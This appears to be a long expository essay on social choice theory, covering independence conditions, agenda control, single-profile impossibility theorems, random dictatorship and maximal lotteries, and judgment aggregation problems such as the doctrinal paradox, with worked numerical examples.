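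Hansson's proof, as Fishburn (1973) presents it, helps explain why fixing the menu doesn't avoid the impossibility. The proof takes any smaller set Y and moves its members to the top of everyone's ranking without changing their order. By unanimity, the winners must now come from Y, so we can treat them as society's choice from the menu Y. Independence makes these imaginary choices consistent enough to fit a single weak ordering, to which Arrow's theorem applies. Hansson's independence condition therefore brings back smaller menus that the group had no reason to care about, and Denicolò (2000), in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives and consistency of choice*, describes it as a link between IIA and consistency across menus.

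### Is the restated condition reasonable?

Fishburn had reservations about the condition, and his recipe for a counterexample gives this case with two people:

| Profile | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | ABCDE | BCDEA |
| Second | ACDEB | BACDE |

Person 1 prefers A to B in both profiles, and person 2 prefers B to A. In the first profile, B is person 2's favourite and person 1's second choice, while A is person 2's last choice. In the second, A is the obvious compromise and B is person 1's last choice. Independence forbids choosing B in the first profile and A in the second, though that seems sensible, because each person ranks A and B in the same order in both.

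The condition even excludes the rule that picks every Pareto optimal alternative. An alternative is Pareto optimal if no other is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose two people have the rankings ACB and CBA, from best to worst. The rule picks A and C and rejects B, because both people prefer C to B. If both move C to the bottom, the rankings become ABC and BAC, and B becomes Pareto optimal. But neither person has changed their ranking of A and B, so independence requires the rule to reject B again because it picked A over B before, even though it rejected B then only because of C.

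Duddy and Piggins (2020), in *A foundation for Pareto optimality*, therefore weaken the condition, requiring only that each loser be defeated by some winner. A winner defeats a loser if the loser also loses at every profile where people are divided the same way over those two. But if the rule must also treat people equally, exclude everything that is not Pareto optimal, and never separate two alternatives between which everyone is indifferent, it must choose all the Pareto optimal alternatives. This equally indecisive rule is the fixed-menu counterpart of Sen's, which ranks x above y only when everyone agrees.

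Denicolò's weak independence applies only when x is the sole winner at the first profile. Together with unanimity, it implies an oligarchy. An alternative loses if all the oligarchs prefer some other alternative to it, and it can't be the sole winner if even one oligarch does. A rule that always produces a single winner can therefore have only one oligarch, because if two oligarchs had different favourites, no alternative could be the sole winner.

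Choosing the compromise in both of Fishburn's profiles violates all three versions, each of which assumes that comparing an alternative with one other can explain why it lost. That assumption is plausible when preferences are unanimous, but much less so for a compromise, whose merit is its position among all the alternatives. When all the alternatives are on the menu, there seems to be little reason to ignore that position.

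### Who draws up the list?

A fixed menu gives power to whoever fixes it. In the seven-voter example, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. A secretary who may shortlist only two alternatives can get x by offering x and y, y by offering y and z, or z by offering z and x. This works whatever rule the group would have used for all three, as long as the group chooses between two alternatives by majority vote.

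In other cases the rule is at fault. Arrow's example is the points system that clubs often use, which here gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. Two members rank the candidates x, y, z, w and one ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with ten points to eight for z. If y is not on the list, first place is worth three points, and x and z tie with seven each. A friend of x therefore has a reason to nominate y, even though everyone thinks y is worse than x. A rule that picks the candidate who beats every other by majority vote would choose x either way.

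Treating the menu as fixed is safest when nobody with a stake in the result controls the nominations and the group will choose only once. If a hiring committee's first choice turns the job down, for example, the committee must choose again from a smaller menu.

### One set of preferences

The British economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that Arrow had no reason to compare profiles. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Others took this to support the approach of the American economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson. A Bergson–Samuelson function assigns a welfare number to every distribution of goods, and only the order of the numbers matters. Samuelson wrote in 1967 that Bergson needed only one of the 2,197 possible profiles for three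 people and three alternatives, and that it could be any of them.

When preferences are fixed, IIA has no effect, because it restricts only what may change between one profile and another, and there is just one profile. Society could use the Borda ranking, for instance, without violating IIA. The meaning of non-dictatorship also changes, because a "dictator" is now anyone whose strict preferences all match society's at the actual profile. Aanund Hylland pointed out that the procedure could be perfectly democratic and this person could simply be on the winning side every time.

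Sen and Arrow replied that if the profile "could be any one", Samuelson needs a ranking for each of them. His real objection is to requiring any connection between those rankings. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the number of profiles is irrelevant to the dispute. A group writing a constitution does not yet know its members' preferences and may well want a connection, such as a rule that extra support never hurts an alternative, but it can adopt such a rule without accepting IIA.

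### Neutrality in place of IIA

Parks (1976), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences*, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, working independently in the same year, found impossibility theorems that need only one profile. They replace IIA with this condition:

- Single-profile neutrality: for all x, y, z and w, if everyone ranks x against y the same way as z against w, then so does society.

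The alternatives must also be varied enough that every possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives occurs among them. With three people, this takes at least 15 alternatives, because 14 give only 2,184 ordered triples, fewer than the number of possible patterns. Different triples can then replace the different profiles used in Arrow's proof. If social ordering and weak Pareto also hold, there is a dictator at that profile.

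Samuelson used a diagram to show that this follows directly for two people. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: Peter and Paul get 50 euros each, Peter gets 60 and Paul 40, or Peter gets 70 and Paul 45. Peter prefers both unequal outcomes to the equal one, and Paul prefers the equal one to both. By neutrality, society must rank both unequal outcomes the same way against the equal one. It can't rank them both as tied with the equal one, because they would then tie with each other, although Peter and Paul both prefer the one with 70 and 45. So society sides with either Peter or Paul, and by neutrality it sides with the same person whenever they disagree.

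What neutrality excludes is any attention to who is rich:

| | Peter before, after | Paul before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Peter is rich | 90, 80 | 10, 20 |
| Paul is rich | 10, 0 | 90, 100 |

Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both. Society must therefore approve both or reject both. If it approves taking money from rich Peter to help poor Paul, it must also approve taking poor Peter's last ten euros for rich Paul.

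In Samuelson's example, person 1 has all 100 chocolates in a box. If it would be better to give 50 of them to person 2, then by neutrality it would also be better to give him all 100, since in both cases person 2 gains and person 1 loses. Samuelson wrote that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

Kemp and Ng had called their conditions reasonable, but after the chocolate example they claimed only that neutrality expresses the idea that nothing but people's rankings should count. Their 1982 proof of this also assumed an independence condition. Parks thought neutrality followed from the absence of interpersonal comparisons, and had not argued that it was reasonable. He required a fixed formula for combining utilities to give the same results however we rescale the utilities. Samuelson instead changes the formula along with the scales, so that the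 ranking of distributions stays the same.

Fleurbaey and Mongin discuss a rule that uses only people's rankings but is not neutral. Suppose Ann and Bob divide ten apples and ten oranges. Ann cares only about how many pieces of fruit she has, and Bob wants an orange with every apple. Each person's score is the percentage of the whole stock that they would find exactly as good as their own fruit. Society then ranks the divisions by the lower of the two scores.

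| Division | Ann gets | Bob gets | Ann's percentage | Bob's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 apples, 2 oranges | 8 apples, 8 oranges | 20 | 80 |
| B | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 50 | 50 |
| C | 8 apples, 6 oranges | 2 apples, 4 oranges | 70 | 20 |

In C, for example, Ann's 14 pieces are as good to her as seven apples and seven oranges, or 70 percent of the stock. Ann favours moving from A to B and from B to C, and Bob opposes both moves. The rule approves the move to B but rejects the move to C, so it violates neutrality. It has no dictator, treats Ann and Bob equally and does not depend on how much pleasure either gets from fruit. It does compare their situations, and someone has to decide that the whole stock is the right standard for comparison.

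If we apply this rule to many profiles, it violates IIA, because Ann's percentage depends on how she compares her fruit with bundles in neither of the two divisions we are ranking, but it satisfies the weak independence condition that Fleurbaey recommends. So with many profiles, the Bergson–Samuelson approach avoids Arrow's theorem by giving up IIA. With a single profile, where no rule can violate IIA, it avoids the theorems of Parks and of Kemp and Ng by giving up neutrality. Samuelson obscured this by praising IIA while rejecting neutrality.

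Fleurbaey and Mongin also dispute the common view that comparing people's utilities is the only way to avoid dictatorship. When a profile consists of utilities, IIA bans such comparisons and also requires that society's ranking of x and y depend only on the utilities from those two options. The utilitarian sum meets this requirement but compares people's utilities. The rule for dividing fruit makes no such comparisons, but its ranking of x and y also depends on utilities from other options.

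## Can a lottery do what a ranking cannot?

Every rule discussed so far gives a definite result for each profile. A rule can instead return probabilities and let a draw decide the result. Arrow pointed out in his 1951 book that anyone who can choose between two alternatives could also choose a lottery over them, in a passage quoted in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017). He thought that a broader concept of rationality that took this into account might resolve the paradox.

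### Drawing a dictator

The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks one person uniformly at random and adopts that person's ranking. At Condorcet's profile, the social ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB, each with probability one third.

Before the draw, this rule meets a natural version of each of Arrow's conditions. It works for every profile and always produces an ordering. If everyone prefers A to B, A is certain to rank above B. In this version, IIA requires that the probability of A ranking above B depend only on how people rank those two, and that probability equals the share of people who prefer A to B. Nobody is a dictator, because in a group of a hundred each person has only a 1 percent chance of getting their way if the other 99 disagree.

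A single draw has to settle all the pairs. If we drew a new person for each pair at Condorcet's profile, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each with probability 2/3. The three results would form a cycle with probability 8/27 in one direction and 1/27 in the other, or one third in total.

Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to lie. A person's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the alternative she ranked first wins. According to *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt 2017), Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when nobody's ranking has ties, random dictatorship is the only rule for choosing a winner by lot that treats everyone equally, never rewards lying and never picks an alternative that everyone considers worse than some other.

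After the draw, however, society has an ordinary dictator. If 99 people rank the alternatives ABC and one ranks them CBA, society has a 1 percent chance of choosing C, which 99 people like least. Those 99 may accept that the procedure was fair and still object to the result.

### How much power can a coalition have?

*Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings* (Barberá and Sonnenschein, 1978) considers all rules that assign each profile a probability distribution over social orderings. A coalition's power over x and y is the probability that society ranks x above y when all its members prefer x and everyone else prefers y. *Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2007) explains that Pareto and IIA imply that a coalition has the same power over every pair. Power must also be subadditive, meaning that the combined power of two disjoint coalitions is at most the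 sum of their individual powers.

The reason is the splitting step from Arrow's proof. Let the members of H rank the alternatives ABC, the members of K BCA, and everyone else CAB. Only H and K prefer B to C. Any ordering with B above C must also have A above C, which only H wants, or B above A, which only K wants. So the probability of B above C can't exceed the probability of A above C plus the probability of B above A. If every power is 0 or 1, as in Arrow's framework, this leads to a dictator. Intermediate probabilities allow H and K to share the power instead.

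A lottery doesn't have to give groups power in proportion to their size. With three alternatives, and no ties in anyone's ranking, society can toss a coin between two rankings that agree only where everybody agrees. If people agree only that A is better than B, for example, it can toss a coin between ABC and CAB. Whenever people disagree about a pair, each side then has a 50 percent chance of getting its way, even if it is 99 people against one.

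With six alternatives this no longer works:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, X, A, Y, Z |
| 2 | A, C, Y, B, X, Z |
| 3 | A, B, Z, C, X, Y |

Only person 1 prefers X to A, only person 2 prefers Y to B, and only person 3 prefers Z to C. No ordering that respects unanimity can satisfy two of these preferences. If X were above A and Y above B, then B would also be above Y, because everyone prefers B to X and A to Y. The same argument works for the other two pairs. So the three people's powers add up to at most 1. Subadditivity requires them to add up to at least 1, so each person has a fixed share of the power, as in a random dictatorship with possibly unequal chances.

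*Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) credits McLennan with showing in 1980 that unanimity and this form of IIA essentially leave only random dictatorships. This is very close to Arrow's theorem, except that a lottery picks the dictator. Pattanaik and Peleg (1986) also arrived at random dictatorship in *Distribution of power under stochastic social choice rules*, but they did not consider their theorem an impossibility result, because it isn't clear that random dictatorship is objectionable in the way ordinary dictatorship is.

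Sanver and Selçuk drop the draw and treat the numbers as a kind of mixed feeling, so society might prefer Paris to Istanbul at a rate of 0.6. They acknowledge that it is not obvious what society should then choose. Dictatorship also returns under a stronger form of transitivity, which requires A to be fully above C whenever A is fully above B and B is above C to any degree. Suppose two people share the power and have the rankings ABC and CAB. Both prefer A to B, and one prefers B to C, so the condition requires A to be fully above C. But the second person prefers C to A, so the condition fails.

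### Maximal lotteries

If society only needs a winner, we can calculate the probabilities from majority votes. The margin m(x, y) is the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Imagine a game in which two players each secretly name an alternative, and the player whose alternative loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names. If p(x) is the probability of x, then for every alternative y,

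Σₓ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0.

The game is zero-sum and treats both players alike, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. Brandt traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. If the number of people is odd and nobody's ranking has ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 65 percent prefer C to A. A hundred people produce these figures if 35 rank the alternatives ABC, 25 BCA, 20 CAB and 20 CBA. A beats B by 10 votes, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 30. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of one third, B one half and C one sixth:

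| Opponent names | Average margin for the lottery |
|---|---|
| A | 1/2 × (−10) + 1/6 × 30 = 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 10 + 1/6 × (−20) = 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−30) + 1/2 × 20 = 0 |

No alternative beats the lottery on average. No other lottery does either, because its result would be an average of these three zeros.

C has the largest victory but the smallest probability. C beats A by three times the margin by which A beats B, so C needs a third of B's probability to offset B's loss to A. B beats C by twice the margin by which A beats B, so A needs twice C's probability to offset C's loss to B. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Random dictatorship would instead choose C with probability 40 percent, A with 35 percent and B with 25 percent.

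If one alternative, x, beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives it probability one. A player who always names x never loses. A lottery that gives any probability to other alternatives loses on average to that player, because it ties when it picks x and loses otherwise, so it isn't maximal.

With only two alternatives, a maximal lottery is the same as majority rule unless there is a tie. Brandt compares this with random dictatorship for three people, two of whom prefer A to B. Majority rule satisfies two thirds of them. Random dictatorship satisfies each of A's supporters with probability 2/3 and the other person with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. Sprumont, however, sees lotteries as a way to reflect diverse opinions and avoid the "tyranny of the majority", and in a vote between two alternatives, a maximal lottery gives a minority of 49 percent no chance of getting the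 one it prefers.

When there is a cycle, a majority may still prefer another lottery to the maximal one. At Condorcet's profile, the maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third. Two of the three people prefer B to C, so both would like to move some of C's probability to B. *Condorcet's Paradox and the Median Voter Theorem for Randomized Social Choice* (Aziz 2015) shows that this kind of paradox persists even if each person sorts the alternatives into only two classes. The maximal lottery is unbeaten only when we average over people as well as over draws.

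### A version of Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt gave a different argument for maximal lotteries in a theorem published in *Econometrica* in 2020. They let society compare lotteries as well as definite alternatives. Their version of IIA requires society's preferences among the lotteries over a set of alternatives to depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries.

Whether a rule that uses lotteries can meet the conditions depends on how people compare lotteries. If people maximise expected utility and can rank the alternatives in any order, no rule that treats everyone equally meets the conditions. A third alternative could show how strongly someone prefers A to B, but IIA prevents the rule from using it, as in Sen's theorem about private utility scales.

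Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four alternatives and a sufficiently varied range of preferences, equal treatment, Pareto and IIA are compatible only if everyone compares lotteries in one particular way. Each person must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when p is more likely than q to give the better result in one draw from each. Someone with the ranking ABC then prefers a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to B for certain, no matter how bad C is. Each person has one vote on each pair of alternatives, so there are no differences in strength of preference for IIA to exclude.

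With at least five alternatives, only one rule meets the conditions. To compare two lotteries p and q, we randomly draw an alternative from each and a person. Society prefers p if that person is more likely to prefer the alternative from p to the one from q than the reverse. The lotteries that society considers best are the maximal lotteries.

For definite alternatives this is majority rule, which can produce cycles, so the theorem drops the requirement that society's preferences form an ordering. Brandl and Brandt instead require these preferences to be continuous (a small change in the probabilities doesn't undo a strict preference) and convex (if two lotteries are both better than a third, so is any mixture of them). They also require a technical symmetry condition. Continuity and convexity are enough to guarantee a best lottery on every menu that includes all mixtures of its members.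 The resulting choices are consistent in that a best lottery stays best when an alternative it gives no chance of winning is removed.

Individual preferences can form cycles too. Suppose someone ranks four alternatives ABCD and compares these lotteries:

- p gives C for certain.
- q gives A with probability 2/5 and D with probability 3/5.
- r gives B with probability 3/5 and D with probability 2/5.

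She prefers p to q, because q gives D with probability 3/5. She prefers q to r, because q gives the better result with probability 10/25 and r with probability 9/25. But she prefers r to p, because r gives B with probability 3/5. So the theorem assumes that people with coherent rankings of the alternatives have incoherent rankings of lotteries. Brandl and Brandt don't see this as a defect, since they think people too often equate transitivity with rationality.

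### Chance and risk

Brandt thinks that choosing a political leader by lottery would probably be controversial, while choosing a restaurant or the music for a party that way seems natural. But some use of chance is hard to avoid. At Condorcet's profile, no rule that treats people and alternatives equally can pick a single winner without drawing lots, and ordinary voting rules also draw lots to break ties. A maximal lottery involves no chance when one alternative beats all the others, and cycles seem to be rare in real political elections.

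When there is a cycle, though, the draw can be controversial. In the earlier example, if A wins, 65 percent of people would rather have C. A small change in the votes can also change the odds abruptly. If 51 percent of people preferred C to A, rather than 65 percent, A's probability would be 62.5 percent and C's about 31 percent, but at 49 percent A would be certain to win.

I think the restriction on attitudes to risk is a bigger problem. Suppose three people have Condorcet's rankings, with a fourth alternative, D, in third place:

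| | First (utility 10) | Second (9) | Third (8) | Last (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | D | B |

D loses to each of the others by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. If these people maximise expected utility, they would all rather have D for certain, because D is worth 8 to each of them and the lottery is worth 19/3, or about 6.3. Under Brandl and Brandt's restriction, they would all prefer the lottery, because it gives each of them something better than D two times out of three. Random dictatorship gives the same lottery here, so it has the same problem.

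Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in support of their restriction. A 2018 study by Butler and Pogrebna found significant evidence that people compare lotteries by which one is more likely to give the better result, including in cases like the cycle above. There is also much evidence that people violate expected utility theory. But the restriction has to hold for everyone and for every lottery, and people seem unlikely to ignore how bad the worst outcome is when it is a disaster.

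### Choosing many times

A group that makes the same choice repeatedly can use a lottery's probabilities as the shares of the time it chooses each alternative. Suppose a canteen serves one dish a day and its customers have the preferences in the example with 55, 60 and 65 percent. In every six days it can serve A twice, B three times and C once, without drawing lots. A language model that answers the same prompt many times can also divide its answers among several alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does this, called Nash learning from human feedback.

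A budget can work in the same way even if the group decides only once. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose among four proposals for dividing a nation's budget between education, transportation, health and the military. Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The maximal lottery gives A and B one sixth each, C two thirds, and the fourth proposal nothing. Instead of drawing one proposal, the delegates can combine A, B and C in these proportions. A, B and C would spend 40, 30 and 20 percent on education, so the combined budget spends 25 percent. Brandl and Brandt point out that their assumptions leave out diminishing returns and the possibility that spending on one department makes spending on another more useful.

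Dividing time or money removes the luck, but strength of preference still matters. If A, B, C and D in the last table are dishes, and people care about their average satisfaction, all three customers would rather eat D every day than rotate among A, B and C.

The treatment of minorities also matters more when the choice is repeated. If 51 percent of customers prefer one of two dishes, the maximal lottery selects that dish every day, and the other 49 percent never get the one they want. Under random dictatorship, they would get it on about 49 days out of 100.

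## Does the same problem arise for judgments and reasons?

Groups also have to decide which claims are true, and some of those claims are reasons for others. In the standard example, from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct was of a kind that would breach it.

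| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are coherent, but the majority answers to the three questions are not. Two judges think the contract was valid, two think there was a breach, and two think the defendant is not liable.

Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Lawyers were mainly interested in the choice between two ways of voting. The defendant loses if the judges vote on the two issues and derive the verdict from the results, but wins if they vote on the verdict directly. A single judge would reach the same verdict either way, so the problem casts doubt on the belief that a panel is wiser than one judge, according to Mongin's *Judgment Aggregation* (2018), which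 adds that the legal literature has found no clear-cut solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* mentions similar observations by Poisson in 1837 and by the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

The philosopher Philip Pettit showed in 2001 that the problem also arises outside law. In his example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these claims. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

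Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. A group can let the majority settle every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views coherent and sometimes overrule a majority. The dilemma can also arise when the questions come up at different times. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If it doesn't want to borrow, its earlier votes commit it to those cuts, whatever the majority now thinks.

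### List and Pettit's theorem

The study of such problems is called judgment aggregation. It uses three basic concepts:

- An agenda is a set of propositions that includes the negation of each one. (It is not a menu of alternatives, which some writers also call an agenda.)
- A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts. It is complete if it includes each proposition or its negation, and consistent if everything in it can be true together.
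- An aggregation rule takes one judgment set from each person and returns one for the group.

List and Pettit's theorem applies to any group of at least two people whose agenda includes two separate propositions P and Q, the proposition "P and Q", and their negations. No rule then meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgment sets.
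- Collective rationality: the group's judgment set is always complete and consistent, and includes every proposition on the agenda that follows from it.
- Anonymity: swapping judgment sets between people changes nothing.
- Systematicity: if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither, and this pattern is the same at every profile.

The court case proves this for three people. "The contract was valid", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to hold that there was no valid contract and no breach, but that the defendant is liable.

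For a larger odd number of judges, we can add pairs of judges in which one answers yes to every question and the other answers no. Each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter, so the argument still works. With an even number, half the judges can accept liability and half can reject it. The court would then have to accept both liability and its negation, or neither.

This result is not quite the counterpart of Arrow's theorem, because it replaces non-dictatorship and IIA with the stronger conditions of anonymity and systematicity. The counterpart of IIA is independence, which requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on who accepts that proposition. Systematicity adds the requirement that the group treat all propositions alike.

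### Preferences as judgments

We can describe a ranking as a set of judgments about which alternative is better. Condorcet's profile then looks like this:

| | A is better than B | B is better than C | C is better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 (ABC) | yes | yes | no |
| Person 2 (BCA) | no | yes | yes |
| Person 3 (CAB) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent because "better than" is transitive. A Condorcet cycle is therefore the same kind of failure as the court's.

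In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) used this translation to derive the theorem for rankings without ties. They build into the logic that "better than" is transitive and that exactly one of any two alternatives is better than the other. The complete and consistent judgment sets are then the strict rankings. Independence becomes IIA, and the unanimity principle, that the group accepts whatever everyone accepts, becomes weak Pareto.

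If the propositions on an agenda are closely enough connected, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity is a dictatorship. Arrow's theorem follows from this result because propositions of the form "x is better than y" are connected closely enough when there are three or more alternatives.

The translation is less exact when people can be indifferent. The propositions then have the form "A is at least as good as B", which a person accepts whether she prefers A or is indifferent. Independence prevents the rule from distinguishing these two cases, so it is a stronger condition than Arrow's IIA, and the resulting theorem is slightly weaker than his. The translation also doesn't cover utilities.

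Another objection is that a preference is more like a desire than a belief. Dietrich and List reply that we can read the propositions as "society prefers A to B" and an individual's judgment set as the propositions she wants to be true.

They suspect a translation in the other direction would be hard to find. The alternatives would presumably have to be whole judgment sets, and each judge would have to rank all of them instead of reporting one. However, *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting* (Porello 2010) derives a theorem of List and Pettit's from Arrow's theorem for the special case of judgments about rankings.

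### Which links between propositions produce a dictator?

Majority voting among an odd number of people cannot produce a contradiction if no contradiction on the agenda requires more than two propositions. Any two majorities have a member in common, and that person accepts both propositions, so the two must be compatible. But three majorities may have no member in common. In the court case, any two of "valid", "breach" and "not liable" can be true together, but all three cannot.

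Contradictions among three propositions don't always lead to an impossibility. Suppose a jury must decide whether Ann was at the scene, whether Bob was, and whether they were both there or both absent. If the number of jurors is odd, the jury can accept each proposition exactly when an odd number of jurors accept it. This rule always gives a consistent result, treats all jurors and propositions alike, respects unanimity, and has no dictator. It is still a terrible rule, since one more supporter can turn a yes into a no.

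To exclude such rules, Dietrich and List add a condition on the agenda. It must contain a contradictory set of propositions that has no smaller contradiction inside it and becomes consistent if we negate some even number of its members. The court's agenda meets this condition, because we can turn "valid, breach, not liable" into "not valid, no breach, not liable", but the agenda about Ann and Bob does not. If an agenda meets the condition and also has a contradiction that needs at least three propositions, any systematic rule that satisfies universal domain and collective rationality has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose every judgment the group reverses.

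If we require only independence, propositions must also be linked in chains. P leads to Q if P implies Q with the help of other propositions on the agenda that do not imply Q by themselves and are compatible with P. Suppose a group has the power to get P accepted. Let everyone accept the helping propositions, and let only its members accept P and Q. The collective then accepts the helping propositions by unanimity, and P because the group has that power, so it must accept Q. The group therefore has the same power over Q.

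In Arrow's theorem, a coalition's power spreads from one pair of alternatives to another in this way. For example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" together imply "A is better than C". Chains of such implications also connect a proposition to its opposite, so a coalition that can get A ranked above B can also get B ranked above A.

Dietrich and List describe two related results. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe showed in 2002 that chains between all the propositions are enough for a dictatorship if an accepted proposition must never be rejected because it gained support. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman found in 2005 exactly when a dictatorship follows without that assumption, for finite agendas and at least three people.

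| Links on the agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every contradiction comes down to one or two propositions | none | majority voting works for an odd number of people |
| Some contradiction needs three propositions or more, and the even-number condition holds | systematicity | dictator or inverse dictator |
| Chains connect all the propositions | independence, unanimity, extra support never hurts | dictator |
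| Chains connect all the propositions, and the even-number condition holds | independence, unanimity | dictator |

The court's agenda belongs in the second row. "Not valid" leads to "not liable", but no chain leads from a no to a yes, so judges can have the power to block a yes without the power to obtain one.

For example, the court could say yes to a question only if all the judges do. In the case above, it would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability. This rule always gives a complete and consistent result, satisfies independence and unanimity, and makes nobody a dictator. It violates systematicity because a yes needs every vote and a no needs only one. The rule is a counterexample to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that only dictatorships satisfy independence and unanimity on the court's agenda.

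All the other rules that meet these conditions for the court are similar. If one group of judges thinks the contract was valid and another thinks there was a breach, the judges in both groups are exactly those who think the defendant is liable. The court must say yes to liability if and only if it says yes to both premises. So a group can win a yes on liability exactly when it is the overlap of a group that can win a yes on one premise and a group that can win a yes on the other. If one of these groups is the whole court, the overlap is the other group, so the same groups can win on all three questions. Repeatedly taking overlaps leads to one smallest group, whose members each have a veto over every yes. This is an oligarchy like Gibbard's, except that the court always reaches a decision.

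### Judgments about what must be true

The links so far come from the word "and" or from the transitivity of "better than". *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, preprint, May 2026) finds that similar links can arise when every judgment is about what must or may be true. Nagai and Ono start with a single proposition p and put "necessarily" in front of it one or more times.

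In modal logic, "necessarily p" is true in a world if p is true in every world possible from there. In one of Nagai and Ono's models, people judge from a starting world outside a ring of other worlds. Suppose the ring has ten worlds, numbered 0 to 9. We can set up the model so that "necessarily p" means that p is true in worlds 0 to 3, and "necessarily necessarily p" means that p is true in worlds 3 to 6. Each further "necessarily" moves the block of four worlds three places around the ring. The agenda therefore reduces to ten claims, one for each block of four neighbouring worlds.

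These blocks overlap. If p is true in worlds 9, 0, 1 and 2, and also in worlds 3 to 6, it must be true in worlds 0 to 3. A group therefore contradicts itself if it accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. Such links connect all ten claims. Nagai and Ono prove that, given these links, any rule that satisfies unanimity and what they call positive-negative neutrality is a dictatorship.

Positive-negative neutrality means that if a set of people is large enough or otherwise sufficient to get a claim accepted, the same set is sufficient to get it rejected, and vice versa. This is stronger than independence, and the result depends on it. Without it, the group could again use the rule of accepting a claim only when everyone does. This rule would never produce a contradiction, because anyone who accepts the claims about some blocks must also accept the claim about any block that those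 blocks cover.

### How could the court decide?

The court avoids the problem if the judges can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. This condition, from *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002), is much like single-crossing preferences. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every question. The three judges in the example can't be lined up this way. Each disagrees with the other two on one question, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, and there are only two ends.

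The court can instead vote on the premises and derive the verdict. This premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. It violates independence, because the verdict depends on votes about other questions. It can also violate unanimity, since it would impose the pay sacrifice on three employees who all oppose it. It also invites strategic voting, since Judge 1, who thinks the defendant should win, can secure that verdict by falsely denying that the contract was valid.

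The procedure also requires agreement about which propositions are the premises. The law settles this for a court, but other groups may not agree. As List and Pettit point out, one person may infer the conclusion from the premises, while another may be so sure the conclusion is false that she rejects a premise.

If the judges vote only on the conclusion, they clear the defendant. The court then has a verdict but no collective view on the contract or the breach, so it can't give reasons for its decision. If it published the majority's view on each issue as its reasons, those reasons would support the opposite verdict.

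Voting on the premises is better than voting on the conclusion at holding liable defendants to account, but it is also more likely to hold a defendant liable by mistake. Suppose each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right on each issue, independently of the others. If the defendant is liable, a judge has only a 49 percent chance of being right about both issues. Voting on the premises then gives the right verdict about 61 percent of the time, and voting on the conclusion less than half the time. But if the contract was valid and there was no breach, voting on the conclusion is right about 89 percent of the time and voting on the premises about 83 percent.

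The court can also take the questions in a fixed order, following the majority unless its earlier answers already settle the matter. In this case, the answer to the last question goes against the majority. If that question is liability, the result is the same as under the premise-based procedure. If it is whether there was a breach, the court finds a valid contract and no liability, so it must conclude that there was no breach, although two judges think there was. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which majority to overrule. For the political party, the dates of the votes set the order.

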